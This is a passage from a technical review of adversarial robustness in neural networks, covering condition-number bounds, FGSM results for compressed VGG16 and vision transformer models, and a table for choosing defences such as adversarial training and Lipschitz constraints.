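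The paper also bounds the instability ratio by the product of the layers' condition numbers. This bound can fail for low-rank layers, because their condition number leaves out the directions they map to zero. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) has a condition number of 1. At x = (0.01, 1), changing the first input by 1% of the norm of x doubles the output, so the instability ratio is 100. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

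The next table gives accuracy under FGSM with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. UCM is a set of aerial photographs, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network and data | Original | Compressed | Compressed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| ViT, UCM | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |

Compression removed about 95% of VGG16's parameters and 73% to 88% of the transformer's, while lowering accuracy on clean images by less than one point. The penalty restored most of the robustness that VGG16 had lost, but only about a quarter of what the transformer had lost on UCM. These results are consistent with the earlier evidence that a few dominant singular values make a network fragile.

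The tests did not include PGD or AutoAttack, and FGSM can greatly overstate the robustness of ordinary networks. In a separate test by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The penalty has therefore repaired some of the damage from compression, but only against a weak attack, which is far from making a small network robust.

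### Choosing a method

The first step is to measure how much accuracy the existing network loses when attacked at the perturbation budget relevant to the application. At a relative budget of 0.010, the ordinary MNIST classifier loses only 0.31 points of accuracy, so there is little for any method to improve. If the loss is larger, the choice of method depends mainly on whether one can retrain the network and whether the application needs a guarantee.

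| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee is essential | Limit how much each layer can amplify | Lower accuracy, often small safe radii |
| Large budget, no guarantee needed | Adversarial training with about 10 or more PGD steps | 6 to 20 times the training time on MNIST |
| Trained classifier, limited computing time | Further training with CURE | 11 to 14 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
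| Small random noise | Jacobian penalty | Can suppress real sensitivity |
| No retraining, known noise | A filter that keeps the best fraction of each direction | Little help where signal dominates |

A guarantee requires a bound, as in the earlier calculation of safe radii. If training ensures that no layer can lengthen a change in its input, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. No perturbation shorter than m/√2 can then change the label, so a margin m of 0.5 guarantees a radius of 0.35. Johnson and Rim point out that constraining every layer restricts the network more than robustness requires, because successive layers rarely amplify the same direction. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a training loss that directly rewards a larger certified radius on correctly classified inputs. It also gives a quicker alternative, penalising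 an upper bound on the network's curvature.

Householder training is worth trying on a ReLU network when perturbation budgets are small and multi-step training is too slow. However, three-step PGD takes about the same time and did better at relative budgets of 0.025 and above. Compression with a conditioning penalty makes sense when memory is the main constraint, but the compressed network will probably need adversarial training too.

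A fair comparison gives each method the same total training time, including tuning and discarded runs. Classifiers should be tested with AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes. Regression networks should be tested by searching for the largest error relative to the solver's output, because a method that only flattens the network's response would otherwise look like an improvement.
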